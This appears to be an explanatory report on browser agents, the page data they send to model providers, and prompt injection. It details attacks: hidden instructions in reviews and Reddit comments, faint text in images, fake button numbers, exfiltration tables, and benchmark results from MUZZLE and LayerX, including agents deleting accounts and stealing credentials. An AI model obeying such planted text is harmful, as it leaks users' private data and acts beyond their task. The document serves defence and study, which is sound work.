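# Browser agents, prompt injection and the data they send to model providers

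## What does a browser agent read, and who receives it?

A browser agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and operate web pages for a user. The user describes a job in ordinary words, such as booking a table or copying figures into a spreadsheet, and the agent opens pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until it finishes or needs help. Perplexity, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all offer one, often inside a browser where the user is already logged in to email, shops and work accounts. This exposes the user in two ways. Strangers can steer the agent with text they put on a web page, and the agent, in normal use, sends the content of the pages it visits to the company that runs the model.

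A model is a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text in response, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It handles text in tokens, each of them a short word or a piece of a longer one. A prompt is the input that a person or a program gives the model. The context is everything the model receives at one step: standing instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps and the current page. A model by itself retains nothing from one request to the next, so the agent has to send it any page that matters to the job as part of the context.

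### The loop

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on securing browser agents, mentions a user who wants laptop specifications from several shops compiled in a note-taking web app. To extend that example, suppose a user asks the agent to compare the price of a laptop at three online shops and save the result in a notes web app. The user is also logged in to webmail in another tab. All three shops are honest, but on one product page a customer has posted a review containing a planted instruction, which is text written in the hope that an AI agent will obey it.

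The harness, which is the software around the model, opens the first shop's page, converts it into a form the model can take in, and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model returns a short text naming an action, such as clicking element 12 or typing the laptop's name into the search box. The harness carries out the action in the browser, then captures the updated page and sends that. This repeats through the shops and the notes app until the model signals that the job is complete or the harness reaches a step limit.

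In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) write the agent's choice of action at step t as π(aₜ | I, oₜ, h), slightly shortened here. The model π chooses the action aₜ based on I, the prompt that contains the task; oₜ, the current page as the model receives it; and h, the history of earlier pages and actions. The user wrote the task in I, and someone else, such as a reviewer, may have written part of oₜ, but both reach the model as tokens in one sequence, which makes injection possible.

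Harness makers decide how much of the history h to include. When Enomoto and colleagues sent only the current page, OpenAI's gpt-5.1 received an average of 6,720 tokens per step. Adding the pages from the previous four steps raised that to 26,184, and adding the previous nine raised it to 39,011. Sending only the changes between pages reduced the last figure to 13,670. Including the history raised the model's success rate by about three percentage points, but it also means that the page with the review may go to the model again while the agent is already working at another shop.

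*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) reproduces one research harness's standing instructions, which list what the model will receive at each step: a structured outline of the page, a screenshot with numbers matching the outline's entries, and a trace of the model's earlier thoughts, actions and reflections.

### Browser, harness and model provider

The browser fetches and displays pages and holds the user's logins. The harness is the software that captures pages, builds the context and carries out the actions. The model provider is the company whose servers run the model and receive the context. One company may fill all three roles, as Google does with Gemini in Chrome. With an open harness such as browser-use, a free software library, the user can choose a provider or run the model on their own computer without one.

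Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, a teardown by security researchers, traces the traffic between Perplexity's commercial browser and the company's servers, where the model runs. The user's request goes from a side panel to the server, and the answer streams back into the panel. When the model's output calls for work on a page, the server sends a task to the side panel, which passes it to a browser extension. The extension then opens a separate connection to the server, over which it receives commands and sends screenshots and page content. Comet's harness therefore runs partly on the user's machine and partly on Perplexity's servers.

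Company descriptions can obscure this split. Microsoft's help page *Browse with Copilot* (August 2026 version) says that all actions "run locally in your browser". The clicks do happen there, but the page also says that Copilot captures and sends screenshots while it controls a tab. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) explains more plainly that the actions of Google's equivalent happen on the user's device, while the model is in the cloud.

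### Four views of the same page

A browser agent can send a page to the model as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and the format determines which parts of the page the model receives.

HTML is the page's source code. It includes nearly everything on the page, such as text, links, form fields, the nesting of elements, and often text that the page's styling hides from human visitors. It is also very long. Enomoto and colleagues report that pages in WorkArena, a test set of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform, run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens.

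Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings and links. It works well for reading an article but loses most of a page's layout and controls. Comet has one command that converts a page to Markdown and another that extracts the accessibility tree.

The accessibility tree is the outline that a browser builds for screen readers and similar aids. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a common way to prepare it. The harness requests the tree from Chrome through the browser's debugging interface, discards entries with no accessible content, and writes each remaining entry as an indented line with an identifier, a role, a name and a value. A button, for example, becomes a line with the word "button", its label and a number the model can use to refer to it. The tree can be much shorter than the HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field for a weight in kilograms, which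 takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of tree. However, the tree depends on how carefully the site's developers labelled the page's elements, and many don't label them carefully, so some harnesses also send a screenshot.

A screenshot is an image of the page, usually just the visible part. It shows colour, position and anything drawn as a picture, but omits link addresses and off-screen content. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate whole computers, uses screenshots in its main tests because every application produces them, while clean structural data may be missing.

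*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before a button low on the page becomes available, while one working from HTML or the accessibility tree may have that button in its context from the start. Similarly, a text view may include a review at the bottom of a laptop's product page as soon as the page loads, even if neither the user nor the agent scrolls that far.

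Enomoto and colleagues measured how the page format affects request size and task success on 330 WorkArena tasks. The accessibility tree averaged 6,720 tokens a step, the tree with a screenshot 7,446, and HTML 56,653, more than eight times the tree alone. Stronger models tended to benefit from the extra detail. At its high reasoning setting, gpt-5.1 completed 73.3% of tasks with HTML and 55.8% with the tree. The smaller open-weight model gpt-oss-20b did worse with HTML, completing 27.6% of tasks compared with 46.4% with the tree. The pattern had exceptions, and WorkArena covers a single workplace platform, so the exact figures may not carry over to shops or webmail. The results suggest that the amount of page content in a request depends partly on which model the harness uses.

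Commercial agents combine these views. Comet can use the tree, Markdown and screenshots. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the extension requires one browser permission to read page text and another to click, type and take screenshots.

### Logged-in sessions and the same-origin policy

A website recognises a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that it gives the browser at login and the browser sends back with each later request. While the cookie remains valid, the user has a session, and anyone controlling the browser can use the account. Microsoft says its Copilot agent can use the browser's cookies, so it is signed in wherever the user is. Microsoft keeps saved passwords and wallet details from Copilot, but this does little to protect an account that is already open, like the webmail in the laptop example.

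Some products avoid the user's sessions by default. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* (July 2026) explains that the built-in browser keeps its own cookies and logins, separate from Chrome, while the company's Chrome extension uses the user's existing profile and sessions. OpenAI also runs a cloud browser on its own servers. A reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* signed in to two sites from an iPhone and could then use them from a Mac, so OpenAI held the session, not either device.

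Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to keep websites apart. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, and the policy limits how code from one origin can interact with data from another. A script on a shop's page therefore cannot read the messages in a webmail tab.

An agent operates the browser from outside, as a person does, rather than running as a script on a page. Zenity Labs describes Comet's actions, which pass through Chrome's debugging interface, as indistinguishable from human input. The same-origin policy restricts code, so it doesn't stop a person from reading a price in one tab and typing it into another. An agent that acts as the user has the same freedom. Text from the shops, the notes app and the webmail can end up in one context, and the model's next action may send any of it to any site the agent can reach.

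Simply extending the policy to agents would break legitimate tasks. The laptop comparison, like Zverev and colleagues' original version, requires moving prices from three shops into a fourth site, so a browser that blocked every such transfer would prevent the task. Zverev and colleagues also argue that the policy would not be enough, since an agent can leak private account details without leaving a site, for instance by posting them in a public comment there.

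### Two exposures, each possible without the other

In the laptop example, a stranger's text in a review could steer the agent once the review enters the context. If the model treats the planted instruction as part of its job, the agent might open the webmail tab and copy something out of it. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* (July 2026) warns of a similar case, in which a malicious instruction could tell the agent to take private information from the user's emails and post it on a public website. Google says that Chrome restricts the agent to sites and actions relevant to the task, but that its safeguards do not guarantee protection.

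The provider receives page content even when there is no attacker. If all three shop pages are clean and the agent makes no mistakes, the provider still receives those pages and the notes app, including any other notes on display when the harness captures the page. *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's June 2026 documentation for a browser extension to its Codex agent, states that OpenAI keeps no separate complete record of the agent's actions in Chrome, but does store whatever becomes part of the context, such as text from pages, screenshots and summaries. According to TechSpot, Perplexity says that Comet may send the text of a page or an email to Perplexity's servers to answer a request, but that passwords and card details stay on the device.

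Each exposure can occur without the other. A user who runs the model on their own computer sends nothing to a model provider, but the review can still hijack the agent. With a hosted model, a perfect filter for planted instructions would still let the provider receive the same harmless pages. Research on one exposure often sets the other aside. Zverev and colleagues, for example, list the model and its provider among the parties they trust, so their security guarantees cover attackers on the web but not what the provider does with its copy. A hijacking can also expose more data to the provider. If a hijacked agent opens the webmail under a hosted model, the provider receives the messages, and the attacker may extract some of them too.

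### Products available in December 2026

The main commercial agents differ mostly in where they act and whose logins they use. The dates are those of the pages consulted, and availability changes often.

| Product | Where it acts | Logins it can use | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | Perplexity's own browser | Sites the user has logged in to in Comet | Zenity Labs, undated |
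| Gemini in Chrome, "auto browse" (Google) | Chrome, for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | Open Chrome tabs; can sign in through Google's password manager with permission | Google, July 2026 |
| Browse with Copilot (Microsoft) | Edge, for Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the US | The user's Edge cookies | Microsoft, August 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Chrome extension, on paid plans | The user's own Chrome | Anthropic, September 2026 |
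| ChatGPT built-in browser (OpenAI) | ChatGPT desktop app | Separate logins made in that browser | OpenAI, July 2026 |

Comet and Copilot were both still available when Exame's *IA no navegador* (2026) described them on 28 November. Google extended auto browse to paying subscribers on Android in the US in August, as Dsilva announced in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (2026). Microsoft's agent was called Copilot Actions until May 2026, when the company also retired the label "Copilot Mode", according to Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026).

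OpenAI announced broader powers for its Chrome extension on 15 October, according to OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), which reports that the extension has 8 million users. In Chat mode, ChatGPT reads the user's open tabs. In Work mode, it can also send messages, fill in forms and download files on sites where the user is logged in. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, could not establish which subscription plans include tab control.

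OpenAI has confirmed that it retired Atlas, its browser with ChatGPT built in. Atlas launched on 21 October 2025 (Reuters, *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas*, 2025) and was only ever available on macOS (Hawkins, *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, 2026). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set the closure for 9 August 2026. Atlas's functions moved to the built-in browser, the cloud browser and the Chrome extension. Security tests that name Atlas therefore describe software that OpenAI no longer maintains, and their findings need retesting before anyone applies them to its successors.

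## How can text on a web page take control of the agent, and how does data get out?

An attacker can hijack the agent in the laptop example with only a customer account at one of the three shops. They write a review of the laptop with a few sentences addressed to any AI agent that reads the page, telling it to open the user's webmail and copy a message to a site the attacker runs. The review contains only ordinary text, and the shop publishes it like any other.

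When the user's agent opens the product page, the harness converts the page for the model. Zverev and colleagues show the result for a shop page that has both a review and a saved payment card. In the accessibility tree, the product's name and price, the review and the last digits of the card become three consecutive lines in the same format, each with a role and a reference number. Nothing in these lines shows that a stranger wrote the review and the shop wrote the card line.

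The harness adds the lines to the context and sends it to the model. The model produces text one token at a time, calculating which token is likely to come next given everything before it, including both the user's request and the review. If the review makes a command to open the webmail more likely than a command to scroll to the price, the model returns the webmail command. The harness cannot distinguish this command from one that the user's request produced, so the browser carries it out and attaches the user's cookie. The webmail service receives a normal request from a logged-in user.

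### Role tags and writing style

Model developers train models on text divided by role tags, which mark each stretch as the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. A web page arrives under the tool tag, which is supposed to mean that the model may use the content but should never obey it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels work in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and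 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. Writing style had the same internal effect as the tag, and outweighed it when the two conflicted.

A classifier's reading of internal activity is indirect evidence, but the researchers also tested how changing the style affected the models' behaviour. They wrote fake reasoning in a model's own style that argued for complying with harmful requests, and the models complied 61% of the time. When another model reworded the same arguments to remove the stylistic marks, compliance fell to 10%. Most of the models ignored a plain fake command on a web page, so training has some effect. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models recognise familiar attacks rather than the source of the text. If so, a less familiar attack is more likely to work.

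### The 2023 paper and the comparison with SQL injection

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea of attacking a model through material it reads, which they called indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed directly into the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application fetches web pages or emails for a model, anyone who can write that text can get instructions to a stranger's model. In one test, they used the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page influenced the sidebar's model even when the user couldn't see them. They compared a model processing fetched text to a computer running a stranger's code, and warned about future assistants that could read a person's email, look up personal data and send messages,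 all of which browser agents can do.

The broader term, "prompt injection", is slightly older. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined it and named it after SQL injection, because both mix trusted and untrusted content. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, and Willison keeps it separate from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to produce something its maker forbids.

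SQL is the language that many programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's search box pastes the visitor's words into an SQL command. A visitor can type characters that end the search term early, then add another command, which the database will run. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's words separately as the value to fill it. The database parses the command before it uses the value, so nothing in the value can become part of the command.

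David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025). He explains that a database treats instructions and data as different things, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that prompt injection may well never get a complete fix like the one that parameterised queries gave SQL injection. Training a model to favour instructions and highlighting which part of a prompt is data are ways of adding the distinction to a system that doesn't have it.

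Escaping, in which a program marks special characters so that a parser treats them as plain text, works poorly with language models. A database parser follows exact rules, so proper escaping keeps an attacker's quotation mark from ending the search term. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often read escaped punctuation as if it still separated one item from the next.

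David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that a model will remain confusable. He says designers should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model controls. With a browser agent, the attacker could do anything the user can do while logged in. His argument concerns current models and does not prove that no future design could separate the two kinds of text.

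### Who can write on the page

Zverev and colleagues describe three positions from which an attacker can reach a browser agent. The attacker may run a whole website, post as an ordinary user on someone else's site, or control a third-party frame, which is a window within a page that shows content from another site. Advertisements often appear in such frames.

An attacker with their own site controls everything on it, but has to get the agent to visit. They could set up a fake fourth laptop shop and use search engine optimisation to push it up the results, a method Greshake and colleagues anticipated. Breaking into someone else's site gives the same control, as does creating a page on a service that lets anyone make one. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Google Form with whatever content the attacker likes.

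A person who posts on a trusted site often controls only some text or an image, but the agent may be going to that page anyway. The laptop review and a Reddit comment are examples. Webmail is similar. If the user asks the agent to go through their inbox, anyone who knows their email address can put text in the agent's context by sending a message.

The browser's same-origin policy keeps code in an advertisement's frame from reading the shop's page, but it doesn't keep the advertisement's text from the model. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that a harness removes the boundary when it captures the page as one text or one image, so the advertiser's words reach the model beside the shop's. Zverev and colleagues mention an advertisement that causes an agent to buy something with a saved payment method. A user who visits only reputable shops avoids the attacker's own site but is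 still exposed to reviews and advertisements on those shops' sites.

### Hidden text and text in images

Attackers can make a planted instruction hard for people to notice by writing it in white on a white background, putting it in an HTML comment (a note in the source code that browsers don't display) or hiding it behind a spoiler tag that a reader has to click. Willison describes an attack by PromptArmor, a security company, on Google's Antigravity, a programming tool with a browsing feature. The instructions were in one-pixel type on a page that looked like a software integration guide. They made the tool collect passwords and code from the user's project and send them to a malicious site through the browser.

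Whether hidden text reaches the model depends partly on the form in which the model receives the page. An HTML comment should reach a model that receives the full source code but not one that receives only a screenshot. The harnesses that Choi and colleagues studied remove invisible content before they summarise a page, but removing it from the HTML doesn't remove text hidden in images. Researchers at Brave, a browser company, put faint text that people wouldn't notice into a picture. When a user took a screenshot of the page in Comet and asked who the picture's author was, the model also read the faint text and followed its instructions, according to Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*.

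Attackers often do not need to hide the text, since someone who has asked an agent to read three shop pages is probably not reading the reviews. The whole attack does not have to be on one page either. Greshake and colleagues described a short instruction that sends the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The security firm Trail of Bits describes a test attack on Perplexity's browser in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). A page contained a fake message from the user, with imitation markers for its beginning and end, which claimed that the user had asked about the wrong page and had authorised another site to receive personal information. The agent went to the other site, found further instructions, opened Gmail and submitted the contents of the emails to an address the testers controlled. The message was written to sound like the user, a kind of imitation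 that Ye and colleagues found effective. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch.

### Changing the task and changing the facts

So far the attacker has given the agent a new job. Choi and colleagues call this instruction injection, and distinguish it from data injection, in which the agent continues with the user's job but relies on something the attacker has falsified. They describe the difference with a formula. Write I for the instructions, T for data the model can rely on (such as the sender's address that an email service supplies), U for data anyone might have written, and A for the attacker's text, which always starts inside U. Slightly simplified, the two attacks are:

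- instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
- data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

In instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions, and in data injection, almost as if the text were part of the reliable data.

Choi and colleagues used a product review to build a data injection that exploits the numbers the model uses to tell the harness what to click. The review contained a line in the harness's format for buttons. The line described a button for reading more reviews but gave it the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model tried to load more of them, and the browser clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attacker could work out the right number beforehand because the numbers ran in sequence.

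The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and an agent called Nanobrowser, but failed on OpenAI's Atlas, which gave items random numbers. Claude in Chrome asked the user to approve the click, but the request didn't identify the button. Choi and colleagues reported the problems before publishing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied.

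In the laptop example, a review formatted like the shop's own price line could lead the agent to save the wrong price. If a customer falsely claims that the laptop overheats, the agent may still report the claim as one customer's opinion. But a fake price line also misrepresents its source, so the false price reaches the notes app as the shop's own figure.

Data injection can also work against some designs that rule out new instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an agent whose planning model writes the whole plan, including the choices the agent may face, without seeing any page. Text on a page therefore can't add a step. But a fake button can still mislead the model that looks at the screen and push the agent into a harmful choice the plan already allowed. The paper calls this branch steering.

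### Exits for data

Exfiltration means moving private data to someone who should not have it. A hijacked browser agent can do this with everyday browser actions. If the planted review has made the agent read a message in the user's webmail, the agent could then pass on that message, or other private details, in any of the following ways.

| Exit | What the agent does | Why the same-origin policy allows it |
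|---|---|---|
| An address that contains the data | Opens a page on the attacker's site, with the message's subject line written into the address | The policy allows a link from any site to any other |
| A submitted form | Pastes the message into a form on the attacker's site and submits it | The policy allows a site to receive its own forms, and also allows forms sent between sites |
| A message | Emails the text to the attacker from the user's account | The webmail site is sending its own user's mail |
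| A public post on the same site | Replies to the review with the user's delivery address from their shop account | The delivery address and the reply belong to one origin |

The simplest way to get data out is to put it in a web address, because the attacker's server receives the full address as soon as the agent requests the page. Brave's researchers did this with Fellou, another browser with an agent. They asked the agent only to visit a page, and instructions on the page led it to open Gmail, read the title of a recent email and request a page on the researchers' site with the title in its address. Some agents can't open arbitrary pages, but Willison points out that they can leak data in the same way by loading an image or offering the user a link.

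The same-origin policy permits these actions because it mainly restricts reading. *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, gives the broad rule that one origin may send information to another but may not receive information from it. Links are a way of sending information, so a ban on sending would stop sites from linking to each other. Microsoft's *Same Origin Policy Part 2* likewise counts both submitting a form and opening an address with data attached as a "write" from one origin to another.

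The agent also gets around the remaining rule, which forbids one site from reading another's content. It opens the webmail directly as a page, and the text stays in its history when it returns to the shop. Wang and colleagues describe this history as the channel between sites. They also point out that data can cross without an attacker. If a page displays another site in a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page and type the summary into a text box there, the agent may copy the framed site's content into the surrounding page.

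Wang and colleagues don't count a person copying text between tabs as a violation of the policy, because the person knows about the transfer and chose it. An agent's copying looks the same to the browser, but the user may not know about it or have agreed to it. Browsers also rely on the user when they require a click before a site opens a pop-up, ask before a site uses the camera, and show the site's origin in the address bar. *What It Is, Not What It Says* observes that these checks presume a user who performs every action and sees every page.

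### Brave's attack on Comet

In July 2025 Brave was developing its own browsing agent and comparing it with others. Brave security engineer Artem Chaikin found that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, the browser passed part of the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes the attack they built to demonstrate the problem.

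They put instructions in a Reddit comment and hid them behind a spoiler tag. The user opened the Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. The agent then followed the hidden instructions with no further action from the user. It went to the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address. It then began to log in to Perplexity with that address, using a version of the site's domain name with an extra dot at the end. Browsers treat this as a different domain, so the existing login did not apply. Perplexity sent a one-time login code to the user's email. The agent opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, read the code, and posted both the code and the email address as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the account.

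The attack used three sites, and the data left through a public post on the site that had contained the instructions. Chaikin and Sahib conclude that the same-origin policy becomes "effectively useless" against an agent that follows instructions on a page. They add that the attacker doesn't need to own or break into any of the sites.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix on 27 July, but Brave's tests the next day found the fix incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would disclose the flaw publicly. Its tests on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, and it published on 20 August. Chaikin and Sahib later added in an update that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that they had reported it again.

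PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications, who said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it. The two accounts may be about different attacks, since Perplexity could have blocked the one Brave demonstrated while variations on it still worked. Two months after the August fix, Brave published the attack that used faint text in screenshots. Willison noted that Brave's post didn't make clear whether Perplexity or Fellou had repaired those newer flaws.

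Brave's demonstration was staged, so it is not evidence that criminals had used the method. Brave also competes with Perplexity, but the steps it published are specific, and Perplexity accepted the report. In a separate audit, Trail of Bits had also reached a user's Gmail by a different method.

### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

An attacker can use an agent to steal data when the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". He lists cases in products such as ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

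The laptop job meets all three conditions. The agent can reach the webmail, the notes and the shop accounts; it reads reviews by strangers; and it can open any web address. Logging out of webmail would help, but the notes app would still contain private data. Avoiding untrusted content is harder, because the agent can't compare the shops without opening their pages. It is also hard to stop data from getting out. Even if the harness allowed only the three shops and the notes app, the agent could post a review containing the user's notes.

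Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. It says that, until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

If a job needs all three, Meta says a person should supervise the agent or some other reliable check should approve its actions. A new session has to start with an empty context, because otherwise it would carry over data from the earlier session.

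Meta's third property is wider than Willison's third condition because it includes changing state, such as buying a laptop or deleting a file. Meta's rule therefore covers the "Buy Now" attack, which causes harm without leaking anything, while Willison's test is about stolen data and doesn't cover it. Meta's rule also affects the laptop job, because saving the comparison in the notes app changes state even if no information leaves the user's accounts.

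The laptop job has all three properties, so the agent shouldn't do it unsupervised in one session. The user could approve each click, form and post, but Meta warns that people may confirm such requests blindly. Even careful users would have struggled with the approval request that Claude in Chrome displayed in the tests by Choi and colleagues, because it didn't say what they were approving.

Another option is to split the job between two agents. The first visits the shops in a browser with no logins, as Meta suggests for a web research assistant. It has A and C, but a hijacker would have no logged-in accounts to use. The second starts with a fresh context, signs in to the notes app and saves the result. However, if it receives a summary written by the first agent, the summary could contain a planted instruction, and the second agent would again have all three properties. The user could prevent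 this by copying the three prices across by hand, but that would leave little for the second agent to do. Any false price from a data injection would still end up in the notes. Meta acknowledges that its rule isn't sufficient protection against misinformation in an agent's answers.

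## How often do these attacks work, and do they occur on real websites?

Meta wrote its rule assuming that some planted instructions will get through, but it is hard to establish how often they do. Published success rates for attacks on browser agents range from under 1% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers ran the attacks and what they counted as success. Some replayed text from real websites and counted an attack only when the agent fully carried it out. Others rewrote each failed attack until it worked, or counted any sign that the agent had begun to obey. The risk to a user also depends on how many hostile pages the agent meets, which has to be measured in a different kind of study.

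### Tests of commercial products

In June 2026 the security firm LayerX announced that it had got six browser agents to hand over a user's login credentials by convincing them that they were playing a game, a method it calls BioShocking. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and three products from smaller companies, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

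Each agent ended up in the user's work account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and copied a file standing in for SSH credentials, which are used to log in to a server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, LayerX used a harmless plaintext file, and none of the six agents flagged the theft as a violation of its rules. LayerX warned that a real attacker could send the agent to any site where the user was logged in, including the webmail in the laptop example.

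According to SecurityWeek, LayerX says it told all six vendors, and OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) reported on 30 June that most of the others had not fixed it. *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, from another security company, PointGuard AI, states that Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, that Perplexity declined to act and that the three smaller vendors did not respond.

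Zenity Labs has published a series of attacks under the name PleaseFix. In March 2026 it announced that attackers could hijack Comet and other agents without a click from the user, read files on the user's computer and steal credentials, including through the password manager 1Password. In August it presented attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Edge at the Black Hat security conference, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

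SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome and Atlas, which reached the agents through emails and posts on X. Zenity used them to take over accounts, carry out phishing and make unauthorised Amazon purchases. It reported the vulnerabilities to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026, but neither company had patched them when Zenity published its findings. Atlas has since shut down, but Claude in Chrome is still available.

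LayerX and Zenity both sell security, so they benefit commercially from alarming results. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury also made a broad claim about the March findings, saying, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." That is close to David C's argument that models cannot separate instructions from data, but attacks on a few products cannot establish it for all agents. The specific results are more solid, since OpenAI fixed what LayerX reported, which it would be unlikely to have done for an invented flaw. Still, the press accounts don't include the number of failed attempts. Success against six out of six products is strong evidence that someone can hijack commercial agents, but it doesn't show how often attacks work, because the published result would be the same whether a researcher needed one try or a hundred.

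### Benchmarks with hand-written and automatic attacks

Benchmarks can measure how often attacks work because researchers can run an agent many times on copies of websites and check what it did. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which the attacker reaches their goal, but it is hard to decide what counts as the goal.

WASP, a benchmark from 2025, tested agents on copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Its creators wrote the attacks by hand and chose where to place them. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports that WASP's attacks succeeded against mainstream web agents 16% to 86% of the time. But *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attacks typically achieved only a partial compromise, often a simple action such as clicking the attacker's link. The range is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker would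 have completed a theft.

Developers at Northeastern University and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built MUZZLE, a system that finds attacks automatically. MUZZLE first lets an agent do a legitimate task and records which parts of each page the agent focuses on. It then picks a place where an ordinary user could write, drafts an instruction to put there and runs the task again. If the attack fails, MUZZLE reviews the record of the run and tries different wording or another place.

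The team tested it in a closed environment with four working web applications: a code-hosting service, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database manager. The attacker's goals included deleting the user's account, adding a stranger to a code project and obtaining the user's password. Each combination of goal, model and harness got five runs, and the results add up to 100 runs. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 71 of them and completed it in 44. The 44 attacks that Syros and colleagues report are these completed runs, so some are repeated successes at the same goal.

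Attacks worked best in replies and comments, which anyone with an account can add and the agent is likely to read, as with the review in the laptop example. New forum posts mostly failed because other posts buried them before the agent arrived. In one run, an agent that was supposed to manage issues on the code-hosting site deleted the user's account on the forum. The sites did not share a login session, but the agent signed in to the forum with the user's stored credentials. Separate sessions therefore give limited protection if the agent can also use saved passwords.

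The gap between 71 and 44 has several causes. OpenAI's GPT-4o often began to follow the planted instruction and then returned to the user's task, especially before an action it could not undo. On the forum it completed 7 of 15 attacks, compared with 10 for the same company's GPT-4.1 and 9 for the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B. In other runs the agent tried to carry out the attack but failed. GPT-4o adopted the goal of adding an eavesdropping feature to a code project in four runs out of five but never finished, which Syros and colleagues attribute to the long form involved. An agent better at filling in forms might well have completed the attack.

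The harness also affected how often attacks succeeded. On the code-hosting site, with the same model, agents completed 3 of 15 attacks under the browser-use library and 7 of 15 under Agent-E, which splits the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect that the other component has started following an attacker's instructions.

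Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's attacks with WASP's fixed template, ten runs each on three of the sites. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and the template in 20%. The comparison favours MUZZLE, because the team chose goals that MUZZLE had already achieved at least once. It does show that attack wording usually kept working once the search had found it. One successful search run took about 15 minutes and ended with a deleted forum account. The models tested are well behind those in current products, so the rates are dated.

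### Real injections, before and after rewriting

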